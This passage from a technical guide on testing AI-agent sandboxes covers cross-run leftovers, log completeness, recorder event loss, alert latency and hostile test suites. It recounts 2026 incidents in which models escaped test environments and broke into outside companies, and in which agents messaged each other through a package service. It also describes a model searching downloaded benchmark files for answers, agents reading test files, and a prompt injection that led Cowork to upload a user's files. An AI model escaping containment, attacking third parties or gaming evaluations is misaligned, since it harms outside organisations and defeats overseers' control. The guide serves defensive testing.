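Leftover data also matters when nobody's privacy is at stake. Researchers usually treat the runs of an agent benchmark as independent, which is wrong if one run affects the next. Casheekar and Tangirala cite an incident at UK AISI in which an agent left instructions and other material that agents in later samples found and used.

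Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, and each success leaves the answer where later runs can find it. Three isolated runs would all succeed 12.5% of the time. With the leftover answer, all three succeed whenever the first does, which is 50% of the time. The average success rate over the three runs rises from 50% to about 71%, although the agent is no better at the task. Leftovers can also lower scores, for example by filling the disk or changing a file the next run needs.

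Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated a harmful leftover using fixed commands and no AI model. Run A sent a local service a request to write a value, which the service did after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Run B started with fresh files but used the same service, and succeeded only if its own starting value was still there.

Run A's write spoiled run B's result in all 150 pairs with a delay. In the 50 pairs without one, run B's own set-up overwrote run A's value. None of the 200 pairs had the problem when the two runs stored their values under different names. The problem also disappeared when the evaluator waited for run A's write to finish, restored the starting value and checked it before starting run B.

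The experiment shows that the order of cleanup matters. If a supervisor resets a service while a write is pending, the write can arrive afterwards and undo the reset. A canary suite should therefore include a marker that run A schedules to appear after the reset. The experiment's delays were artificial, so 150 out of 200 isn't an estimate of how often real benchmarks go wrong.

The delay affected run A's score too. Only 50 of the 200 writes counted as successes when the evaluator scored the run as soon as it stopped, but all 200 counted when the evaluator waited for the writes to finish.

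Casheekar and Tangirala then examined the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks to see what happens to unfinished work (including live processes), whether state is reset or deliberately kept, and what evidence supports counting runs separately.

| Benchmark | Unfinished work and live processes | Reset or kept state | Evidence that runs are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
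| WorkArena | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| OSWorld | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| SWE-bench | Partial | Explicit | Explicit |
| τ-bench | Not applicable | Explicit | Explicit |
| ToolSandbox | Not applicable | Explicit | Partial |
| TheAgentCompany | Not reported | Partial | Partial |
| RE-Bench | Not reported | Partial | Partial |
| Cybench | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
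| AgentCanary | Partial | Explicit | Explicit |

Eight benchmarks state clearly what they reset or keep, but none fully explains what happens to live processes. For example, RE-Bench's agents can run long computations in the background, but its documentation doesn't say what happens to these when time runs out. The question doesn't apply to τ-bench and ToolSandbox, whose tools finish their changes before returning.

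Only one person classified the documents, and the ten benchmarks aren't a representative sample. Some may have safeguards that their documents don't describe. The review therefore shows gaps in documentation and doesn't show that any published score is wrong.

Casheekar and Tangirala propose that evaluators keep an "open-effects record" of anything that might outlast a run. Each entry names the process, account, file or job, gives an identifier for looking it up, and notes whether it has finished and whether another run could reach it. For a request to delete something, the entry should include evidence that the deletion happened. Even if the record is empty, the evaluator still needs to check the system itself, because the software that fills in the record may have missed something.

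## How do you check that the log recorded what happened?

To check a log, the tester performs a numbered series of actions in the sandbox and then looks for each one in the log. Reading the log alone can't reveal a missing entry, because the log would look the same if the action had never happened. The test also has to cover busy periods, when recording software is most likely to lose entries, and the moment the supervisor destroys the sandbox.

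### What a useful record contains

After a run goes wrong, an investigator needs to work out what the code did and how the sandbox responded. The table lists what to record, including details that are easy to leave out.

| Record | Easily forgotten detail |
|---|---|
| Code | The exact text that ran, including any scripts it downloaded |
| Processes | Each process's parent, start time and end time |
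| File changes | The file's real location, after following any links |
| Network attempts | The account used, as well as the destination |
| Refusals | Which control refused the action |
| Limits reached | The limit's value at the time |
| Reason for a kill | Which component ended the process, and why |
| Result of cleanup | Anything the supervisor failed to destroy |

A log can have an entry for every action and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database request but not the query or the data returned. The paper proposes separate measures for whether an action appears in the log and whether its entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action.

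When a sandbox is killed, the evidence of why can be lost with it. NVIDIA's *Debugging OpenSandbox Sandboxes*, a guide for developers who run agents' code on Kubernetes, describes two outcomes when code uses too much memory. If the kernel kills only a child process, the sandbox survives and its count of out-of-memory kills can confirm the cause. If the kernel kills the whole sandbox, that count is no longer readable, so software outside the sandbox queries the server for up to five seconds to get a reason.

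An exit code is weaker evidence of why a process ended. Code 137 normally means that SIGKILL ended it, but both the out-of-memory killer and a supervisor enforcing a deadline use SIGKILL. The log should therefore allow "unknown" as a cause, as with Inspect's timeout reasons.

### Recording inside the sandbox, at its boundary and on the host

The simplest record comes from the agent's own software, which logs each tool call. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this record can miss. In its example, an agent follows tampered instructions and runs a script. The agent's record contains one successful command, while the operating system's record shows a process opening a private key and connecting to an unapproved server.

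A recorder in the host's kernel covers every process in an ordinary container, and the hostile code can't alter the record unless it escapes. With a microVM, the recorder has to run in the guest kernel to record individual processes, and code with administrator rights in the guest could stop it or edit its files.

| Position | What it captures | What it misses | What hostile code could alter |
|---|---|---|---|
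| Inside, in the agent's software | Tool calls and their output | What the resulting programs do | Any record that the agent's user can write to |
| Inside, in a microVM's guest kernel | Processes, files and connections in the guest | Events after the guest stops | The recorder and its files, with administrator rights in the guest |
| At the boundary, in a network proxy | Connections that pass through the proxy | File changes inside, and the content of encrypted traffic unless the proxy can decrypt it | What it sends, but not the proxy's stored entries |
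| On the host, with a container | System calls, processes and resource use | The purpose of an action | The volume of events, which may overload the recorder |
| On the host, with a microVM | The virtual machine monitor and its total resource use | Individual processes and files in the guest | Little, unless it escapes |

Anthropic encountered the last case in 2026 with Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine. Companies asked why their endpoint detection software, which checks employees' computers for signs of an attack, couldn't monitor the agent. The virtual machine that contained the agent also kept the security software out, so the software could detect only a single process and not the activity inside it. Administrators can now export event logs from Cowork afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

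An operator who replaces containers with microVMs should repeat the log test, because a host recorder that captured every file change in a container may capture none in a microVM.

A kernel recorder's position also affects which actions it logs. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues note in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) that a recorder placed after all the security checks captures only permitted actions. This suits their purpose of tracing what changed on a system, but a sandbox's log also needs to include refused actions.

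A recorder that reads a system call's arguments before the kernel does can log the wrong details. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of Linux's 407 system calls take at least one argument that points to the program's own memory. If the program changes that memory between the two reads, the log might name a different file from the one the kernel opened. The tester should compare the name in the log with the file that changed.

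#### An authorised call in the log

Even a complete log may not reveal an attack. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to work, so its network proxy allowed that destination. Outside researchers reported that instructions hidden in a file led the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on the same service. The proxy approved the destination, and the upload went through.

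Anthropic describes the same difficulty with instructions hidden in a tool's output. Once the agent has followed them, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. In the Cowork case, you couldn't tell the upload from normal use with a log that recorded only destinations, but you could with one that identified the account. Anthropic's fix also checks identity, as the proxy now accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

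### How to run a log test

The tester starts with a list of actions, kept outside the sandbox, and gives each action a number that should appear in the log. The number can be part of a file name, a process's arguments or a request to a local server. The list should cover every row of the first table and include actions by child processes and scripts as well as by the first program.

The tester then runs the actions and confirms from outside the sandbox that they took place, for example by checking the disk and the server's records. For refused connections, the tester also does a control run with the network policy off. If an action never happened, the tester marks it "not tested" rather than counting it as a missing log entry.

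#### Share recorded

You can measure how complete the log is by dividing the number of actions that have a matching entry by the number that took place. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses nearly the same formula, but its denominator is the number of events on a list of mandatory events. That list has to come from somewhere other than the log, because you can't count the missing events from the log alone.

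The tester has to match log entries to actions by identifying number and check that each entry's details are right. Comparing totals isn't enough, because if the recorder loses 60 entries and writes 60 others twice, 1,000 actions still produce 1,000 entries.

#### False entries

A false entry describes something that didn't happen or attributes an action to the wrong program. To find false entries, the tester looks for an action to match each log entry.

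*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found false entries in 68% of 2,334 records in a public archive of agent test runs. The grading software repeated the correct actions to calculate a score, and the archive stored those actions as the agent's own. In 58 of the affected records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct sequence.

No attacker was involved, and every recorded action took place, but the error was about who had performed them. In a sandbox test, the supervisor's set-up and cleanup commands could cause the same confusion, so each log entry should identify the program responsible.

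#### Delay

The delay is the time from when an action happens to when its log entry reaches storage outside the sandbox. The tester should time both events with the same clock and report the longest delay as well as the typical one.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder called Nitro that deliberately delays writing entries to disk, collecting them in memory to save work. It empties its first set of buffers every 200 milliseconds and its second every second, so an entry could spend about 1.2 seconds in the kernel before going to disk.

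#### Checking the comparison

The comparison program needs a test too. The tester can delete a few entries from a copy of the log and see whether the program reports them as missing.

In a similar test, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, removed every tool call from 48 records. A check for the names of required tools flagged only 24 of them, because the other 24 tasks had no required tool. Comparing them with a second record of completed calls flagged all 48. However, both records came from the same process, so a crash could have damaged them together.

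### Example: 940 entries for 1,000 actions

Suppose a test performs 1,000 numbered actions in 96 seconds, at ten a second except for two seconds in the middle. During those two seconds, it performs actions 501 to 560 while a second process makes harmless file requests as fast as it can. The log contains 940 of the 1,000 actions.

| Part of the test | Actions | Entries | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
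| First 50 seconds | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Two-second burst | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Last 44 seconds | 440 | 440 | 100% |
| Whole test | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

This recorder keeps 94% of entries on average, but it loses every step of a five-step attack if all five fall within the burst. If it instead lost 6% of entries at random, the log would contain 4.7 of the five steps on average, and the chance of losing all five would be less than one in a million.

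The average also depends on how much quiet time the tester includes. If the test included 99,000 more actions at the slower pace and all of them were recorded, the recorded share would rise to 99.94%, but the recorder would still lose everything in a burst.

The likely cause of missing entries is a full buffer. The kernel puts entries into a fixed amount of memory, and another program moves them to disk. If entries arrive too quickly, some recorders discard the new ones and others overwrite the old ones. *WOOTdroid* (2026), which describes a recorder for Android phones, notes that some tracing systems overwrite old entries silently. A single missing connection can then hide where a suspicious file came from.

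The tester should therefore report the share of actions recorded in each second, the longest run of missing entries and the results for each type of action. In this example, the log recorded 0% of the actions in the worst second, and the longest run of missing entries is 60 actions.

The recorder should also number its entries before they enter the buffer, so that any loss leaves a gap in the numbering. For the sandbox in the example, the log would then show that 60 or more entries were missing and when. That wouldn't recover them, but an investigator would know not to treat their absence as evidence that nothing happened.

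### The super producer study

*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces the term "super producer" for a process that generates more events than the recorder can handle. Such a process needs no administrator rights. Its events may be harmless, but they use capacity that the recorder needs for every other program's events.

The team tested three widely used Linux recorders, Sysdig, LTTng and Linux Audit, on virtual and physical machines. They controlled how quickly the super producer generated events and counted how many each recorder processed. They then repeated the test with the largest buffers each recorder could use without crashing the system.

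| Recorder | Loss with 1 processor core | Loss with 32 cores | Loss with 32 cores and the largest buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 31–33% | 98.5–98.9% | 86–88% |
| LTTng | None | About 60–72% | 50–52% |
| Linux Audit | Nearly all | Nearly all | Over 99% |

More cores increased the losses because the programs could generate events on all of them, while each recorder processed those events on only one thread. Larger buffers helped somewhat, but if events keep arriving faster than the recorder can remove them, a larger buffer only delays the loss.

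In a simulated attack on a web server, the recorders captured nothing about the attacker's connection in at least 107 of 120 attempts. Putting the two web applications in separate control groups made little difference, because both still shared one recorder.

A recorder can avoid losing events by using more processor time or by making programs wait, but then a program that generates a huge number of events slows down everything else. Jiang and colleagues found average slowdowns of up to 59.1% with such recorders.

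Their remedy, NODROP, makes each thread process its own events. When a thread's buffer fills up, the thread has to use its own share of processor time to empty it before continuing. A super producer therefore mostly slows itself down. NODROP lost no events in the tests. Its overhead for applications averaged 6.58% compared with Linux with no recorder, slightly less than Sysdig's. Some programs had much higher overhead, including 30% or more in some tests of a simulated mail server.

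#### Later measurements

Recorders have improved since 2023, but they still lose data. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues compared a recorder called Nitro with two earlier ones, QuickLog2 and eAudit, under heavy load. QuickLog2, which extends Linux Audit, lost more than 90% of its log data in six of seven tests. It lost 31% in the other test, which compiled the Linux kernel, so ordinary software development can cause losses without an attacker. eAudit, which is newer than QuickLog2, lost at most 4.9%, and Nitro lost at most 2.2%.

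Houssel and colleagues ran tests that produced a known number of events, such as 50,000 new processes. Four recorders that build a graph of how programs and files affect each other lost 90–100% of events in most tests. eAudit, which writes a simple stream of events, lost none.

In *No Provenance Left Behind*, Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2025) examined the effect of the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next. In one test, the recorder eAudit lost nothing with Linux's default scheduler but about 15% with either of two alternatives. Loss can therefore depend on the host's settings, so a rate measured on one machine isn't a reliable guide to another.

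Mao and colleagues also point out that NODROP needs a particular Intel hardware feature and can crash mainstream kernels. Their alternative, Venus, is a scheduler that uses reinforcement learning to hold back programs that generate too many events. They observed no losses under Venus in tests where Sysdig lost between 39% and 98% of its events under other schedulers. They don't claim a formal guarantee against losses, and some programs took much longer to exchange messages under Venus.

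A sandbox operator can also reduce the load by recording fewer kinds of event, or limit the processor time each code block can use. Either change needs a new log test, because recording fewer kinds of event may remove useful entries, and the processor limit may be too high to prevent a burst.

### AgentSpy: a recorder for whole agent runs

AgentSpy, released in October 2026, runs an agent in a Firecracker microVM and records the agent's processes from inside the guest. Every run starts from the same disk image. Recording starts after the environment is ready and stops before AgentSpy collects the results, so its own set-up work doesn't appear as the agent's behaviour. A program outside the microVM then copies the records to the host.

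For general analysis, AgentSpy combines Linux Audit's record of system calls with a separate record of network traffic to list the commands, files and servers the agent used. For security analysis, it uses another recorder, Falco, with rules against actions such as reading private keys or contacting unapproved servers.

Bühler and colleagues used the record to find behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. They examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test in all three runs. In 16 of them, the agent had done something unrelated to the task, such as contacting an irrelevant service. In six combinations, it had read the benchmark's test files.

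The security rules detected 14 of the 18 attacks that the agent carried out, with no false alarms in the other 32 runs. All four misses involved the same attack, which changed a setting in the agent's own workspace. The rules allowed such changes, and the setting would have done harm only if the agent had used it later.

These figures measure detection, not whether the log is complete. Bühler and colleagues describe the system-level evidence as complete, but none of their four research questions covers lost entries. Linux Audit lost nearly everything in the super producer study. AgentSpy records only the agent's processes and leaves out some frequent system calls, which should reduce the load. A test with numbered actions and a burst of activity would show whether that is enough to prevent lost entries.

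They found no statistically significant slowdown. With ten runs in each condition, however, the experiment could detect only a large effect.

It is also hard to connect system events to the agent's instructions. *AgentSight* (2025) matches system events to messages between the agent and its model. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such matching fails when an action happens later or in an unrelated process. Its recorder labels processes, files and connections to preserve the link, with an average overhead below 8%. A log test should therefore include a delayed action, such as one program writing a file that another program runs a minute later.

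### Why tamper evidence doesn't prove completeness

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. In a hash chain, for example, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. A digital signature can show who supplied the entries, but neither method can reveal an action that was never logged.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an invented company whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments and passes every check. The company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

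Signed log entries can't show that the log is complete, however good the cryptography is. If two runs are identical except that the second sends one unlogged email, both produce the same signed entries, so examining those entries can't tell the runs apart. Detecting the email requires an independent record, made at a point that every email must pass through.

Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. The chain failed because the entries were already wrong when they were added to it.

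The tester can reproduce this problem by leaving one numbered action out of the log before the software signs it. The signature check should pass, and the comparison with the outside list should fail. If the comparison passes, it doesn't detect missing actions.

An independent record has limits too. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* points out that even several controls together can't establish that nothing happened outside the system. A log test can prove that the recorder captured the 1,000 actions in the test, but not that it would capture actions taken by a route the tester didn't think to include.

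### Keeping the log after the sandbox is gone

Cleanup deletes a log stored only in the sandbox before the cleanup result can be recorded. The supervisor should therefore send entries to separate storage while the code is running and add the cleanup result afterwards.

Copying the log when a run finishes works only if the run finishes normally. AgentSpy still collects its records if the agent fails or times out. But a separate overall time limit could shut down the microVM before the copying is complete.

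To measure how much of the log a crash can erase, the tester performs numbered actions at a steady pace and cuts the microVM's power partway through. The tester then compares the stored log with the local server's record and counts how many of the last actions are missing. If the test performs ten actions a second and the last 12 are missing, the sandbox can lose about 1.2 seconds of evidence in a crash.

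The tester should then restart the supervisor and check the end of the log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) lists faults to look for, including half-written entries, gaps and duplicates. The supervisor should mark a damaged last entry as incomplete instead of quietly deleting it or treating it as valid.

A supervisor could prevent such losses by waiting until each log entry is safely stored before allowing the action, but doing this for every system call would be very slow. It could wait only for a few serious actions, such as using a credential or sending data outside the company.

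### How long until a person is alerted?

A complete log doesn't protect anyone if nobody looks at it until the next day. The alert needs its own test, because notifying a person takes longer than writing the log entry.

Suppose a hostile test uses a canary credential that should trigger an alert. The operator's security software collects logs every 15 minutes.

| Event | Time since the action |
|---|---|
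| The code uses the canary credential | 0 seconds |
| The entry reaches outside storage | 2 seconds |
| The security software collects the log | 11 minutes |
| The software sends an alert | 11 minutes 20 seconds |
| An engineer opens the alert | 26 minutes |
| The engineer stops the sandbox | 29 minutes |

A faster recorder would save at most two seconds here. Sending entries as they arrive would save about 11 minutes, and a better system for reaching the engineer might save most of another 15 minutes. Even then, the code could send a stolen file in a few seconds. To prevent actions that fast, the sandbox has to block the connection or stop the code automatically, and the alert is used for the investigation afterwards.

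Some auditing tools aren't designed for live alerts. HarnessAudit, a framework by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), records tool calls, messages and access to resources through channels that agents can't manipulate, and takes snapshots before and after the run. It evaluates the agent's behaviour only after the run has ended, which is suitable for a benchmark but too late to stop an agent in production.

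The tester should use the normal alert system and repeat the test at different times, including nights and weekends. The person on duty shouldn't know when a test is coming, but someone with authority must be ready to confirm that it is a test. The tester should measure the time until a person acknowledges the alert, because an alert can go unread after it is sent.

To complement the hostile test, the tester also runs a day of ordinary, permitted agent work and counts the alerts. Too many false alarms would make a real one easier to miss. Anthropic saw this with Claude Code's permission prompts. Users approved about 93% of them and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

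## Why is a sandbox that was never attacked in a test unreliable?

Some parts of a sandbox stop a runaway program, clean up after it and raise an alarm. They run mainly when something has gone wrong. If one of them is broken, ordinary jobs still finish normally, so nobody notices the fault until the sandbox has to stop hostile code. A hostile test runs these parts on purpose, at a time when a failure does little harm.

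### Faults that ordinary jobs don't reveal

Suppose a supervisor has run 10,000 programs like the one that totals sales figures, and every one finished within its time limit. The code that kills a program at its deadline has never run, so it might contain a misspelt file name or lack permission to kill a control group without affecting any of those jobs. In Muku's tests, the launcher that left a child process running after every shutdown had shown no sign of a fault while the agents were working.

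Cleanup is a partial exception because it runs after every job. But most jobs leave behind only what the developers expected, such as a few temporary files. The cleanup code that handles an unresponsive credential service, or a supervisor restart halfway through teardown, may never have run. Alarms are even harder to judge from normal use, because working and disconnected alarms are both silent when nothing is wrong.

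Code of this kind is a common source of serious failures in other software. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 198 severe failures that users had reported in five widely used systems that store or process data, usually across many machines. It classed 48 of them as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other 150 failures.

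| What was wrong with the error handling | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| It shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| The developers had left a note to finish it later | 2% |
| It was wrong in some other way that any test reaching it would have exposed | 23% |
| It had a more complex bug | 34% |

The first four rows add up to 58%, which is the share that simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught.

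One of the unfinished handlers caused a problem much like a termination failure in Hadoop MapReduce, which splits large computations across many computers. The developers had written "TODO" where the cleanup code should have been. When a central component restarted, which was rare, jobs hung and their processes did not exit. A user reported having to log in to each of 4,000 machines to try to kill the processes.

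These developers had tested their software with unit tests, randomly injected errors and automatic bug-finding tools. In all but one case they had also anticipated the error and written code to check for it. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest starting from each piece of error-handling code and working backwards to construct a situation that reaches it. Sandbox developers can likewise list everything the supervisor should do when something fails, and write hostile tests that force it to do each one.

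Such tests rarely need a production-sized system, since 98% of the 198 failures could occur on three machines or fewer. However, 77% needed more than one event, and the order of events mattered in most of those. A suite that tries one hostile behaviour at a time could therefore miss a fault that appears only when, say, a program reaches its deadline while the supervisor is saving a snapshot.

None of the five systems in the study was a sandbox, so it is evidence about software in general. It also can't show how likely any one error handler is to be broken, because it sampled only failures and so left out the errors that software handled correctly. Its sample came from bug reports, which cover few misconfigurations, and misconfigurations are a large part of the trouble with sandboxes.

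### How long a fault can stay hidden

Protective equipment such as a gas alarm can fail without anyone noticing. Safety engineers call the average chance that it is broken when someone needs it the average probability of failure on demand. If the equipment fails at a constant rate λ, and engineers test it at regular intervals of length T, find every failure and repair it at once, this probability is about λT/2, as long as λT is small.

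The equipment works just after a test. The chance that it has failed since then grows steadily to about λT just before the next test, so the average over the interval is about λT/2.

If a sandbox's kill function breaks on average once every two years (an invented figure), λ is 0.5 a year. With weekly tests, T is 1/52 of a year, and λT/2 is 0.0048, or about 0.5%.

| Time between tests | Average chance that the kill function is broken when needed |
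|---|---|
| One week | 0.5% |
| One month | 2% |
| One year | 21% |
| No tests for four years | 57% |

The last two rows use the exact expression, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), because λT is no longer small. The 57% is an average over the four years. The chance that the function has broken rises during that time and reaches 1 − e^(−2), or 86%, by the end of the fourth year.

A sandbox control doesn't wear out like a gas alarm, but it can stop working when an engineer changes something around it, such as the kernel or a network rule. In its technical report on the escape of its models from a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI warns that gaps often come from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Such changes come in bursts, so a constant λ is only a rough model, but it is good enough to show how much the testing interval matters.

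The formula also assumes that the function worked at the start. Somebody normally checks this when a gas alarm is installed, but nobody has checked it for an untested sandbox. If there is a 20% chance that the kill function never worked, the chance that it is broken is already 20% on the first day, and after four years without tests it is 89% instead of 86%. With weekly tests, such a fault would last a week at most.

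The formula also assumes that the need for the function arises at random moments. That is reasonable for a program that hangs by accident, but an agent looking for a way around a limit will keep trying until it finds a moment or a place where the limit doesn't hold. The formula therefore underestimates the risk from such an agent.

### Written settings and actual behaviour

A configuration file records how someone intended the sandbox to work. The host may not support a setting, another file may override it, or the setting may apply to the wrong machine. Reviewing the file can catch mistakes in it, but not these problems. Rabin and colleagues found keys exposed to untrusted code on a platform they had configured carefully. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy's scores have the same limitation, because nearly all the scores come from documentation.

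Specialists can be wrong about their own settings too. Engineers and security staff at UK AISI spent two weeks using AI models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of the institute's research platform. They found several, including a previously unknown one in the cloud environment that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

The parts an operator builds itself deserve the most suspicion. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor in its products have been dependable, but that its own network proxy failed, letting Claude Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's service. The company had already expected home-built parts to be the weakest, and had focused its review on them when it prepared the sandbox behind claude.ai.

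The proxy worked as designed, so the sandbox would have passed a test that tried to reach a forbidden address. It would have failed a test that tried to send a canary file to a different customer's account, and that failure would have exposed the mistaken assumption that an approved address is safe for every purpose. Testers should therefore base the expected response on what the sandbox is meant to protect. If they copy it from the settings, the test will repeat any mistake in those settings.

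Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code. In three of the vulnerabilities that outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, the prompt asking the user to trust a project worked, but the project's files could run code before the user agreed.

This is one company's experience, and established components have flaws as well. But there is good reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, because capable attackers have been trying to break gVisor and the kernel's filters for years, whereas a custom proxy may have been tested only by the people who wrote it.

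### The disclosures of July and August 2026

In July and August 2026, four cases became public in which AI models had reached the internet from test environments meant to prevent it. All four happened during evaluations of the models' cybersecurity skills.

#### OpenAI

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal package service, a third-party product called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to escape.

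OpenAI had intended its controls to block unauthorised outbound traffic and keep the models' network activity visible. According to its technical report, an internal team had already noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with others through the package service, and had seen cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

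The package service then failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI took it offline and found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable parts and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents began exploiting a different flaw in the same product.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected that activity to the break-in.

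#### Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment. Neither company knew until the review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

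Anthropic later found a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It happened in January 2026, in an environment from the same partner that a misconfiguration had also left open. About six months therefore passed between this incident, the earliest known, and the discovery of the misconfiguration in July. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company also found that models had made use of misconfigurations in its sandboxes, but had not compromised anything outside them.

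#### Meta and Moonshot

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. The companies had designed the sandbox to isolate the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). But a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet", according to a Meta statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The model, Muse Spark 1.1, then broke into another company's systems. Irregular says, according to Cyber Daily, that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier and that no sandbox escape took place. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) nevertheless questions whether Meta's sandboxing and real-time detection were adequate.

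In the Moonshot case, the American company Frontier Security was evaluating Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released for anyone to download. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier expected the environment to block outside access, but the network settings allowed some traffic, including connections to the code-hosting site GitHub. The model downloaded the benchmark's public files and searched them for answers, but didn't attack anyone.

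Frontier had built the environment with UK AISI's Inspect framework and called the open route a leak in the sandbox. AISI rejected this and said users are responsible for configuring the tool. The settings allowed traffic that the people running the test believed they had blocked, which is consistent with both accounts. Moonshot did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. That article describes the model as breaking out, which is too strong if the route was open all along.

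| Model's developer | What the testers believed | What was wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models could reach only the package service | Unknown flaws in that service | An alert, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in |
| Anthropic | Models had no internet access | A misconfiguration left access open | A review of past runs |
| Meta | The sandbox isolated the model | The same fault at the same partner | Meta announced it six days after Anthropic's report |
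| Moonshot | The environment blocked outside access | The settings allowed some traffic | Frontier noticed what the model had done |

### What a hostile suite could have caught

A simple test would probably have caught the Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot faults. Before the evaluation starts, a code block tries to connect to an outside server that the tester controls. If the server receives anything, the evaluation doesn't start. *Arctic-SWE*'s start-up check is similar.

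The tester should run the code block on every machine the agent can reach, including the practice targets. In Anthropic's case, the misconfiguration affected machines that Claude accessed during the exercise, so a check made only where the agent starts might have passed. Anthropic says that careful checks of all routes to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

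The results for OpenAI's environment would have been mixed. A suite could have caught several of the weaknesses:

- The agents exchanged their first messages without exploiting any flaw, because OpenAI had given them a shared login that let them write to the package service. A canary test with two sandboxes running at once would have shown that one could leave data for the other.
- On 19 July, agents took control of an underlying machine through a flaw in the Linux kernel that was already public. A test for known kernel flaws, or even a check of the version number, could have revealed it.
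- The alert on 27 June reached people who could have stopped the run. A drill that continued until somebody stopped the sandbox might have shown that the staff on call had no clear rule for when to do so.

A suite of known attacks would not have included the unknown flaws in the package service, but a tester can assume that such a flaw exists and check the consequences. The tester runs harmless code on the package service itself, as if an attacker had already taken it over, and records which addresses the code can reach. If the code can reach any site on the internet, the isolation of every sandbox depends on the package service having no serious flaws. OpenAI's new design assumes that any single service may be compromised.

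AI models are now good enough to help search for new flaws, which is a different job from running a fixed test suite. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under evaluation try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally with a second sandbox around the one under attack. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. OpenAI is building tools that use its models in a similar way. A model's failure to escape is limited evidence that the sandbox is secure, because another model or a longer run might succeed.

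### Do hardened components need a local test?

Skilled people have attacked gVisor and Firecracker for years, and fifty short tests are very unlikely to find a flaw that they all missed. An operator who uses either one might therefore see no point in testing it again.

A local test mostly checks the installation rather than the component itself. It can show whether the container started under gVisor, whether the memory limit applies to it, and whether the supervisor kills the whole control group or only the first process. The makers of gVisor can't know any of that. Irregular's misconfiguration would have had the same effect even with better isolation software.

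Hardened products can have flaws too. In October 2026 the security company AIR reported a weakness in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used tool for running code in isolation. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that data could leave through a server that the filter approved, and quotes AIR's co-founder as saying that from the sandbox's side "everything looked fine". The flaw seemed to have been there for a long time. An ordinary local test suite would probably have missed it too, so this case is a better reason to add a second layer of defence than to run local tests.

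Operators can reasonably leave the search for flaws inside an established component to its makers and outside researchers, but they need to test for themselves their own settings and the code they wrote to connect the components.

### Would a formal proof be better?

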